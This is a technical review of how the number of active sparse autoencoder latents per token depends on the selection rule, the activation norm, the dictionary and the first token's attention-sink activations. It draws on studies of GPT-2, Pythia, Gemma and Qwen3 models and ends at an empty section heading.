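# How the number of active sparse autoencoder latents varies across token positions and contexts

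## Sparse autoencoders and the number of active latents per token

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or even millions. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use this method because single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a neuron that can respond to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Dictionary directions are often easier to label than neurons. The number used varies from word to word and may range from one to more than eighty.

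### From text to active latents

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write the update from one layer to the next as

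$$z^{(l+1)} = z^{(l)} + T^{(l)}(z^{(l)}),$$

where $T^{(l)}$ is the $l$-th block of the network. Reading the vector at one layer gives one activation per token. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model of 2019 that many of these experiments use, an activation has 768 coordinates. A text of 128 tokens therefore yields 128 activations at each layer. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder treat each of them separately, although an activation already carries information about the earlier text.

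The encoder and the decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary unit, or latent. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which detects it, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its value. The two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. The encoder first computes a number for each latent, called its pre-activation, and $\sigma$ then sets most of these to zero. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few latents are nonzero.

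A latent is active on a token if its value in $f(x)$ is above zero. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the definition in set form, which for a whole dictionary reads

$$S(x) = \{\,j : f_j(x) > 0\,\}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,|S(x)|.$$

The set $S(x)$ is the support, and its size $|S(x)|$ is the token's active-latent count, or per-token L0. The quantity on the right is the mean L0, the average of $|S(x)|$ over many tokens. Papers often call both "L0", which can mislead, because three tokens with counts of 1, 2 and 3 have the same mean L0 as three tokens with counts of 2, 2 and 2.

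### Four selection rules

The function $\sigma$ is the autoencoder's selection rule. Which rule the designers chose determines whether the count can vary at all.

The oldest of the common rules is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative pre-activations to zero and keeps every positive one. It does not fix the number of active latents, so if 200 pre-activations are positive on a token, 200 latents are active. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which affects the number of active latents only indirectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the penalty also shrinks the values that remain positive. A barely positive latent counts as much as a strong one, and Ayonrinde (2024) warns in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse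 Autoencoders* that such weak values may be false positives that raise L0.

JumpReLU removes weak values by giving each latent $j$ its own learned threshold $\theta_j$. Pre-activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. The number of active latents still varies from token to token, and the training penalty now applies directly to that number. The designer cannot choose the mean L0 in advance. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, had to vary the penalty weight between 0.0008 and 0.004 to bring the mean L0 of their JumpReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small close to 16, 32 and 64.

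With TopK, the rule of Gao and colleagues, the designer picks a number $k$ and the encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each token, so a comma and a technical term normally both have $k$ active latents. The count can be lower than $k$ because common implementations also discard any selected value that is not positive. Gao and colleagues report that the selected values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. On their sample texts, the count matched $k$ from 20 to 320 but was often lower than $k$ at 640.

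BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, where a batch is the group of activations that the autoencoder processes together in one training step. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across all the tokens. This total is exact, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, but individual tokens may have more or fewer than $k$ active latents. Ayonrinde arrived at nearly the same rule at the same time, called it Mutual Choice, and stated its underlying assumption that the largest pre-activations are likely to contribute most to the reconstruction.

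A rule that ranks a whole batch is awkward once training is over, because a token's latents would depend on whatever other text happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a single threshold at inference, that is, when they apply the finished autoencoder to text. They take the smallest surviving value in each of a number of batches and average these minima:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) : z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

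where $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. Every latent shares this $\theta$. The count on a token then depends on that token's activation alone, but nothing holds the average at $k$ any longer: a text with unusually many strong pre-activations will have a higher mean L0 than the training data had.

### The rules on three tokens

This example uses a dictionary of four latents, $k = 2$, and three tokens A, B and C with the pre-activations shown below. BatchTopK keeps the six largest of the twelve values, which are 9, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The JumpReLU column uses thresholds of 3.5 for the first three latents and 1.5 for the fourth.

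| Token | Pre-activations | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | (6, 5, 4, 0) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under TopK, all three tokens have the same number of active latents but different reconstruction errors. Suppose for simplicity that the decoder directions are perpendicular and of unit length, and that all four values together would reproduce each activation exactly. The squared error on a token is then the sum of the squares of the dropped values. TopK has no error on A, drops 3 and 2 on B (an error of 13), and drops 4 on C (an error of 16), for a total of 29. BatchTopK drops the value 1 on A and keeps the 4 on C instead, so the errors are 1, 13 and 0. This reduces the total error to 14 with the same average number of active latents.

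Under TopK, the third latent of C is inactive because two others on the same token are stronger, even though its value of 4 is as high as that of the second latent of B. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the rule, since a latent can drop out when others outrank it even though the evidence for it is still there. BatchTopK extends this competition to the whole batch during training. If A is replaced with a token whose pre-activations are (9, 8, 7, 0), the six largest values in the batch become 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5, and the count of B falls from 2 to 1 although its own pre-activations are unchanged.

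Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call this an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very large values crowd out more informative latents with moderate ones. On the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, they first restricted each batch to a smaller pool of candidate latents, then applied BatchTopK within the pool. With two of their ways of choosing the pool, the share of latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens was two to three times as high as under plain BatchTopK. This share reflects how often individual latents fire, not how many fire per token, but it shows how strongly the details of selection affect which latents are active.

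The order of the tokens by count also differs between the table's columns. B has the highest count under ReLU, followed by C, but C has a higher count than B under BatchTopK. Real autoencoders differ by more than this because each encoder is trained with its own rule, so the pre-activations differ too.

### Published distributions of the count

Papers report mean L0 more often than counts for individual tokens. An early example of such counts is in the BatchTopK paper of December 2024, where Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some activations and more than 80 on others. The distribution has a separate peak at the low end, which comes from the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, a special token that some models place before the text. Bussmann and colleagues interpret the spread as support for their hypothesis that the number of dictionary latents in an activation varies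 and that a fixed $k$ is too restrictive.

The relative size of the spread is unclear because the paper's text does not say which model or value of $k$ produced the distribution. Its experiments cover GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. A count of 80 would be five times the average if $k$ was 16, but only a quarter above it if $k$ was 64. The spread alone is also weak evidence about the activations, since BatchTopK will produce unequal counts whenever some tokens have larger pre-activations than others. The reconstruction errors make the hypothesis more convincing. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed both models' activations better than TopK did, so using fewer latents on some tokens and more on others reduced the overall error.

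In November 2024, Ayonrinde published a second distribution of active latents per token, from autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. It has two peaks, a lower one at about 10 latents, which comes from the BOS token, and a higher one around which most tokens lie. Ayonrinde scaled every activation to the same length before encoding, so differences in length cannot explain the spread.

More recent papers also report counts, but under conditions that make them hard to compare. Yao and colleagues report counts on Pythia-160M that range from 103 to 394 with the complexity of the text. However, a separate predictor estimates that complexity from the activation and sets $k$ accordingly, so the range is set by the predictor and doesn't measure how many latents the activations require. In *PEAK* (2026) the count varies freely, but the data are images. *PEAK* applies BatchTopK with $k = 32$ to a diffusion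 model, a type of image generator, whose activations form a grid of 16 by 16 patches. This gives an average of $32 \times 256 = 8192$ active latents per image, and a notable number of images are well above or below that. Central regions have more active latents than background areas, which *PEAK* attributes to detailed content. The corners also have many, which fits that explanation less well because corners seldom contain detail. Measurements on text are needed to tell whether position has a comparable effect in language models.

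### Rule, norm, dictionary or data

The norm of an activation vector is its length. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the model Llama-3.1-8B, notes that the norm varies across positions and rescales every activation to a common norm before encoding. Without that step, a longer vector pointing the same way has larger pre-activations (offsets aside), and more of them may exceed a threshold. The question of norm comes up most often for the first token, because it is usually an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention of later tokens whatever its content. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one.

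The count also depends on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point to the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent for each. Every count would then be 1, whatever the activations looked like. At realistic sizes, the designer's choice of mean L0 changes what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a mean L0 of 10, 200, 750 and 2000. At 10 and 2000, the decoder directions appear to blend several correlated features, the separate properties that the latents should isolate, while 200 looks close to right. The evidence at 750 is mixed, and the paper suggests that this setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others. This may be partly because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU can adjust the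 threshold for each. An active latent in a badly tuned dictionary may therefore represent several features, making the count lower than the number of features present.

Some tokens may have more active latents because their activations are more complicated, which is how most readers interpret a high count. This complexity can be measured by the local dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary near a given activation. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) defines it as the dimension of the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface of possible activations at that point. A token in a region of high local dimension might well need more latents, but a high count alone does not establish that the token lies in such a region, because the rule, the norm or the dictionary could also have caused it.

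## How the norm of an activation changes the count

The norm is the easiest possible cause of a high count to analyse, because it appears directly in the encoder's arithmetic. Leaving offsets aside, the pre-activation of latent $j$ is the inner product of its encoder direction $w_j$ with the activation $x$:

$$w_j \cdot x = \|w_j\|\,\|x\|\,\cos(w_j, x).$$

A latent's score is the norm of the activation $x$ times the norm of the latent's encoder direction times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Doubling the norm of $x$ doubles every score but leaves the cosines unchanged. Suppose the encoder direction has norm 1 and a latent is active when its score is above 10. The latent is then active if its cosine is above 0.2 for an activation of norm 50, or above 0.1 for an activation of norm 100.

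The norm of an activation can change the number of active latents with JumpReLU and BatchTopK. It has no effect with ReLU without offsets, because the threshold is zero and lengthening the vector cannot change the sign of a score. It also has no effect with TopK without offsets, because multiplying all of a token's scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

### A dictionary of random directions

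The number of extra latents that a longer vector activates depends on how many cosines lie just below the required value. A dictionary of random directions gives a rough idea, though no trained autoencoder matches it. Such a dictionary could have 16,384 encoder directions of length 1 and no offsets, in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The cosines between these directions and any given activation roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, so most of the directions are nearly perpendicular to the activation.

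Now set the threshold at 4 standard deviations of the scores on a token of typical norm. For a token whose norm is $r$ times the typical one, the scores spread $r$ times as far, so the expected number of active latents is

$$N(r) = 16{,}384 \times \big[1 - \Phi(4/r)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the typical norm, about 0.5 latents pass by chance. At 1.5 times that norm the number is about 63, at twice the norm about 373, and at ten times about 5,600. The limit for very long vectors is 8,192, half the dictionary, because every latent with a positive cosine eventually passes. All these extra latents come from chance alignments and represent nothing about the token.

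### What training changes

A trained encoder adds an offset to each score. A negative offset effectively raises the latent's threshold, which a longer vector can overcome. With a positive offset, a latent with a slightly negative cosine may be active on a short vector and inactive on a longer one. Many encoders first subtract the decoder's offset from the activation, and for these the relevant norm is that of the difference.

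Trained encoder directions affect the count more than offsets do. A latent that activates by chance adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction and usually makes it worse, so training adjusts encoder directions to make this less likely. This is easiest when the high-norm activations are similar to each other, because one latent can represent their common direction while the others learn encoder directions that give it negative scores. The activation at the first position is an example, which *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as fixed and high in norm.

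The low BatchTopK counts on BOS tokens may be an example. The forum post *BatchTopK* contrasts them with a TopK autoencoder that activates 32 latents on BOS tokens, which suggests that $k$ was 32 for this distribution. Unless the experimenters rescaled the activations first, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder activated few latents on vectors that probably had the largest norms in the data.

### Rescaling each token or the whole dataset

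The simplest way to remove the effect is to divide each activation by its norm. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of an activation's coordinates and scale the result to length 1 before encoding it and computing the reconstruction error. In the random-direction model, every token then has the same expected count. A trained encoder still subtracts a learned offset $b$ after this step, so the length of the vector it encodes can vary between $1 - \|b\|$ and $1 + \|b\|$. If $b$ is small, this range is much narrower than that of the original norms. The autoencoder no longer reproduces the original norm, so its user must store the norm separately to put a reconstruction back into the language model.

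Dividing the whole dataset by one number, such as its average norm, brings the activations of different models and layers to a similar scale but preserves the ratios between tokens' norms. The random-direction model still gives about 0.5 active latents for a token with the average norm and 5,600 for a token with ten times that norm. If a paper describes its activations only as "normalized", readers therefore can't tell whether the norm could have influenced its counts.

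Some developers remove the longest vectors instead. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen Team filters out activations with extremely large norms to stabilize training. These activations appear most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence. The autoencoders use TopK, so their counts are fixed at 50 or 100. With a threshold rule, the same filter would leave the first token's count poorly controlled, because the encoder would receive vectors far longer than any in its training data.

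### Cosine-scored autoencoders on Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper, measured what happens when the score depends less on the norm. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on the residual stream of Qwen3-8B at layer 18, using 500 million tokens of web text and BatchTopK with $k = 80$. The standard version computes its scores as inner products. The alternative uses

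$$s_j(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_j) + b_{\text{enc},j},$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's offset and $b$ sets the overall scale. The exponent $a$ controls how much the norm counts. At $a = 1$ the score is an inner product again, up to that scale, and at $a = 0$ only the direction matters.

They made the change because the norm of an activation mostly doesn't affect what the language model computes. Before each attention or feed-forward block, Qwen3-8B applies RMSNorm, which rescales the activation $x$ to $\sqrt{d}\,x/\|x\|$ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Two activations with the same direction but different norms therefore give the block the same input, while an inner-product encoder gives them different scores.

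Naihin and Stambler let training choose $a$, starting from zero. A single exponent shared by all latents settled at 0.258. When each latent had its own, the mean was 0.076 and none exceeded 0.5. The random-direction model shows how much difference these values would make to the expected number of chance activations, with the scale set so that the count at typical norm is the same in every column:

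| Norm relative to the typical token | $a = 1$ | $a = 0.258$ | $a = 0.076$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 373 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 223 | 6 |

Cosine scoring without a learned scale failed because the latents' values were too small for the decoder to reproduce activations at full length. In an early run, 97% of the latents stopped firing. With a learned exponent, reconstruction was as good as in the standard autoencoder, with about 77% of the variance explained, but the dictionaries differed in content. When a classifier could use only one latent, its average accuracy over eight tasks was 66.7% with the standard dictionary and 81.3% with per-latent exponents, both averaged over three training runs. Individual latents were about equally easy to label in both dictionaries.

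To find out what the standard dictionary held instead, Naihin and Stambler matched its latents with those in the cosine dictionary that fired on similar tokens and had similar decoder directions. They matched 8,661 latents, which left 55,789 unique to the standard dictionary. These unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the highest norm, compared with the 25% expected if the norm made no difference, so Naihin and Stambler call them norm-conditioned. The figure for latents unique to the cosine dictionary was 57%.

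They also report that, on tokens where latents unique to the cosine dictionary fire, the standard autoencoder has 328 active latents per token and the cosine version has 122.

On the highest-norm quarter of tokens, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original activations. If the same latents stayed active as an activation grew, its reconstruction would grow in proportion, offsets aside. The overshoot is therefore indirect evidence that additional latents pass the threshold on high-norm activations and add to the reconstruction. Different passages of the paper give different ratios for the cosine versions, between about 0.55 and 1.

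### Which tokens the counts describe

Both 328 and 122 are well above 80, the average that BatchTopK imposes during training, so the sampled tokens are unusual. A token enters the sample when certain latents fire on it, so a token with many active latents has more chances to be included. The averaging method can also raise the figure. If one token has 20 active latents and another has 140, their plain average is 80, but averaging over the 160 activations, with each contributing its token's count, gives 125. Naihin and Stambler do not specify how they averaged, but even if each token counts once, the sample over-represents tokens with high counts.

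This kind of selection should raise the cosine figure most directly, since cosine latents decide which tokens qualify. It probably raises the standard figure too, because 57% of the activations used to select the sample are in the highest-norm quarter, where the standard autoencoder tends to have extra latents. The ratio of 328 to 122 is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary token. Both autoencoders should average about 80 active latents over all tokens, and the score mainly changes how those latents are distributed across tokens.

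Appendix G of the paper breaks results down by norm quartile but reports only the variance explained and the length of the reconstructions, not the number of active latents. The 86% figure allows a rough estimate of those counts. The standard autoencoder averages 80 active latents per token. If all of its activations came from norm-conditioned latents, it would have about 276 active latents per token in the highest quarter and about 15 per token elsewhere. If half did, and the other half were spread evenly, the figures would be about 178 and 47. The paper does not give the actual share. The standard autoencoder reconstructs the three lower quarters as well as the cosine-score version does, which would be surprising if it had only 15 active latents per token there.

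A few vectors with very large norms could cause much of the pattern. Neither the training recipe nor Appendix G mentions excluding first tokens, and Qwen3-8B is one of the two models in which *Qwen-Scope* most often finds extreme norms on those tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations, the very large coordinate values that produce these norms, through Qwen3-8B's 72 blocks. They appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. Each layer has two blocks, so they are present from layer 7 almost to the end, including at layer 18.

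In Appendix G, the mean norm for the activations of the standard-only latents is 9,689, which is 48 times the mean over sampled tokens. (The main text uses the same factor of 48 for how strongly the latents fire.) The mean over sampled tokens is therefore about 200. For the average to reach 9,689, a considerable share of the firing must occur on tokens with norms in the thousands, but a quarter of all tokens cannot have norms that large if the overall mean is 200. The quartile therefore probably mixes a small group of extreme tokens with many whose norms are only somewhat larger than usual.

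The reconstruction figures for the highest-norm quarter also need care. The standard autoencoder's "variance explained" there is −183.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, so its squared error is 184.5 times the variance within the quarter. The autoencoder explains 77% of the variance overall, and the two figures are consistent only if the variance within this quarter is at most about 1/200 of the variance of the whole dataset. Naihin and Stambler say the quarter's variance is comparatively small, but a factor of 200 is hard to believe for the longest vectors. They may have computed the two figures on different tokens or averaged them differently. An independently trained autoencoder for the same model scored −136 on the same measure, so the failure is not peculiar to their training run.

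Changing the score without retraining also changes the mean L0, but not in a consistent direction. When Naihin and Stambler applied the cosine score to the weights of a trained standard autoencoder, mean L0 fell from 80 to 55 in one experiment and rose from 80 to 500 in another. Reconstruction worsened both times. A threshold fitted to one scale of scores has no clear meaning on another, so these results show that the count is sensitive to scale, but not whether long vectors are responsible.

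The TopK runs separate the norm's effect on the count from its effect on what the latents learn, because every token had 80 active latents. The cosine score still improved single-latent accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 11.8 under BatchTopK in runs of the same length. Naihin and Stambler attribute part of this improvement to removing the effect of the encoder direction's length, $\|w_j\|$, from the score. With TopK and inner products, a few latents with long encoder directions were active on most tokens, and 92% of the dictionary never fired. Their JumpReLU autoencoders ended training with a mean L0 in the thousands, so the study provides no evidence on JumpReLU, whose per-latent thresholds might compensate best for differences in norm.

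### Whether the norm carries information

Calling the extra latents an artefact assumes that the language model doesn't use the norm. The main evidence for this assumption comes from an experiment without an autoencoder. Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. They used KL divergence to measure how much each swap changed the model's output probabilities. At layer 18, swapping directions had 219 times the effect of swapping norms. Across the three layers they tested, this ratio grew with depth from 87 to 2,560.

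Swapping directions is a more drastic change than swapping norms, however. It replaces nearly everything the activations of two unrelated tokens represent, whereas swapping their norms changes little if both are of ordinary length. A second test replaced the direction with a random one or multiplied the norm by a factor between 0.5 and 5. At layer 18, the random direction had only 3.5 times as much effect as the change in norm, far below the ratio of 219 from the swaps.

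The norm can also act through the residual stream. A block reads the normalized activation but adds its output to the unnormalized one, so an activation twice as long receives the same addition and changes direction only about half as much. Later layers therefore change the direction of a long activation less. Near the end of the network, few layers remain where this could matter, which is consistent with the ratio growing with depth.

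In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk from the Qwen Team, Qiu argues that massive activations serve to rescale the rest of the activation. If one coordinate is enormous, dividing by the norm makes all the others very small, so the next block receives a vector with almost none of the token's ordinary content. If this is right, an encoder that responds to the extreme norm detects something the model uses, although the activation's direction also carries this information.

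Among the eight classification tasks, the sentiment of Amazon reviews is the exception, which Naihin and Stambler attribute to the norm carrying useful information. The standard dictionary reached 91.5% on this task, and the one with per-latent exponents reached 88.0%. Their other variants make this explanation more plausible. A version that removed the norm from the latents' values altogether reached only 79.5%, while the one with a shared exponent of 0.258 reached 92.4%, slightly above the standard. Some dependence on the norm seems to help with sentiment, but it can be much weaker than the dependence in an inner product. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences among the top scores may be noise.

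The evidence on shallow layers is less clear. Naihin and Stambler removed one decoder direction at a time from the activations and checked whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted the effect on the model's output. The cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of latents at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The test is biased towards the inner product, because the length of the removed piece equals the inner product of the activation with that direction. The shared exponent learned in training was also only 0.025 at layer 9, lower than at the deeper layers, whereas one would expect it to be higher if the norm were most informative at layer 9.

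Models with LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, differ most from Qwen3-8B. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of latents for which the cosine predicted better fell from about 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24, and the deep layers of Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B showed a similar decline. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling, preserves some information about the norm, but they have not tested this. The explanation is incomplete, because doubling an activation also doubles its mean and spread, which leaves LayerNorm's output practically unchanged. For the output to contain information about the norm, the norm would have to be correlated with some aspect of the activation's direction. GPT-2 small, the source of several published counts, also uses LayerNorm, so the results from Qwen3-8B may not apply to it.

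## The first token and attention sinks

In most language models, the first token's activation has by far the largest norm in the text. Yet published counts of active latents for BOS tokens are among the lowest, so the norm alone does not determine the count. The mechanism that makes the first activation so large also makes it nearly the same in every text, so an autoencoder trained on it can represent it with very few latents. An autoencoder trained without the first token has no latent for it, so its count there may be very high, though this is inferred rather than measured.

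### How massive activations arise

Researchers first described massive activations and attention sinks separately. Sun and colleagues (2026) credit Dettmers and colleagues (2022) with identifying extreme values in a few coordinates of large language models, and cite Xiao and colleagues (2024) for attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) then showed that the two usually occur on the same tokens. Sun and colleagues explain how one leads to the other, mainly using Meta's 64-block Llama 2 7B.

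The process starts in the attention blocks. Attention weights normally depend on the text, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. Each attention block therefore multiplies the first token's normalized activation by a matrix that is the same for every text. In trained models, this turns the activation towards a particular direction, $s$.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever points along $s$. In Llama 2 7B this is the fourth block. It computes two sets of weighted sums of its input and multiplies them in pairs. For the few coordinates that become massive, the two sums in a pair are nearly proportional, so their product behaves like a square. If $h$ is the normalized input, which has length $\sqrt{d}$ in a model of width $d$, the output in such a coordinate $k$ is roughly

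$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\, \cos^2(s, h),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. An input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.8 produces an output 64 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.1, so only tokens that point closely along $s$ get extreme values. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which is why they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

The block adds these values to the residual stream, where they stay for most of the network. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates. Block 62 of Llama 2 7B then adds values about the same size as the original ones but with the opposite sign, which returns the activation to an ordinary length.

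Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a sequence. Sun and colleagues tested every token in each model's vocabulary in that position, and 99.65% of them produced massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3-8B. The lowest share among the seven models was 98.4%. The exceptions are mostly rare characters that training hardly affected. Tokens rarely produce massive activations later in a text. Those that do are mainly punctuation marks, and they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the attention blocks process them much like a first token.

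### From massive activations to attention sinks

Normalization turns these activations into nearly constant vectors. For example, in a model of width 4,096, ordinary coordinates might have a size of about 1, while the first token has one coordinate of 3,000. RMSNorm rescales every activation to length 64, the square root of 4,096. An ordinary token's activation is already about that long, so it barely changes. The first token's activation shrinks by a factor of 47, which leaves about 64 in the massive coordinate and about 0.02 in the others. Two such first tokens with unrelated ordinary coordinates would have a cosine of about 0.9995. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations differed before the amplifying block but had cosines approaching 1 after it.

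Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can draw on. The inner product of the query and a key is that key's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because keys depend on normalized activations, the first token's key is nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions, so a head can easily learn queries that match the first token's key better than any other. If the first token has a score of 7 and 99 other tokens have scores of 0, the first token gets about 92% of the weight.

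The head then adds almost the same vector to the current token regardless of the text, which is close to switching the head off. Because softmax weights must add up to 1, there are few other ways to do this.

### Long activations without sinks, and sinks without long activations

A token can be an attention sink without having a massive activation. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They used 100 billion tokens for the standard version. In the table of selected results, the sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are, and the last column gives the largest activation value.

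| Design | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization at each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalizing | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All five models predict text about equally well. The second normalization, known as sandwich normalization, removes most of the activation's extreme norm but leaves the attention sinks. Training only on later positions removes the sinks but leaves the extreme norm. A sparse autoencoder receives only the activation, so the norm can raise the first token's count of active latents only where that norm is large, and a token can be a sink without having a large norm.

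Some newer models have weaker sinks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, discusses a gate of this kind in connection with Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The gate reduces the share of attention on the first token from about 46.7% to 4.8%. If it also removes the massive activations, as in the experiment above, an autoencoder may not need to treat the first token of such a model differently.

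Other changes are less effective. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which the developers gave the model a separate, learned sink. This sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to use as few attention links as possible. The prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, while attention to the BOS token almost disappeared from layer 5 onward. This result is about attention, so the BOS activation may still have a large norm. Comparing the number of active latents at BOS in the original and fine-tuned models would show whether the sink itself affects that number.

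### A fixed BOS token

The best evidence on counts comes from Bussmann and colleagues, whose distribution of active latents per token has a peak at low counts from BOS tokens. They explain the peak by saying that BOS activations do not contain much information. This is true in a strict sense, because the BOS token is always the same and attends only to itself. Its activation at a given layer is therefore identical in every text and carries no information beyond the fact that the token is BOS.

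A single latent is enough to reproduce it. Let $v$ be the BOS activation and $b$ the decoder's offset. A latent whose decoder direction is $(v - b)/\|v - b\|$ and whose value on this token is $\|v - b\|$ gives the reconstruction

$$b + \|v-b\| \cdot \frac{v-b}{\|v-b\|} = v.$$

This works for any norm of $v$. Every other latent only has to stay below its threshold on this one vector. The offset could in principle equal $v$ and leave the BOS token with no active latents, but the decoder adds the offset to every reconstruction, so all other tokens would then need latents to cancel it.

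The training data also push an autoencoder strongly toward learning $v$. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens in sequences of at most 128. If each sequence began with a BOS token, the autoencoder received the same vector at least 7.8 million times, or about 32 times in each batch of 4,096 activations. If that vector was ten times as long as the others, it contributed 44% of the total squared length in 128-token sequences. Latents firing on it by chance would then have greatly increased the loss, so training would have suppressed that firing.

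This explanation of the low peak is an inference, although the peak itself is a measured count. The explanation is also compatible with more than one active latent, such as the 10 or so in Ayonrinde's autoencoders. Those autoencoders received activations of equal norm, so errors on the BOS token were penalized no more heavily than errors on any other token. Training may therefore have put less pressure on the autoencoders to remove surplus latents there.

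### The recurring first-token latent in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per token, so their results on GPT-2 small concern individual latents and reconstruction errors instead. They trained autoencoders of different sizes and in different ways on layer 8, then examined the most frequently active latents. In every autoencoder, the third most frequent was a latent for the first token. It was active on about 30% of all tokens, well above the 10% threshold for a dense latent in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025).

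Its most common value is between 14.6 and 14.8, and values this large occur only at the first token. We would expect such a narrow range if the first activation has nearly the same direction in every text. Since all inputs have length 1, differences in norm could not have widened the range much.

The first token makes up only 1.6% of the tokens in contexts of 64, the length used in these experiments. About 95% of the latent's activations must therefore be on other tokens, where its values are much smaller and have no recognizable meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that these come from interference, in which other activations happen to point slightly in the first token's direction. TopK may make this more common because it selects $k$ latents on every token, even if some are weak.

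The first-token latent also always seems to have a counterpart with a nearly opposite decoder direction, which may cancel these unwanted activations. Although its direction matters at only one position in 64, the first-token latent is active on almost a third of all tokens, and its counterpart can add another active latent.

### Easy to reconstruct, but with content missing

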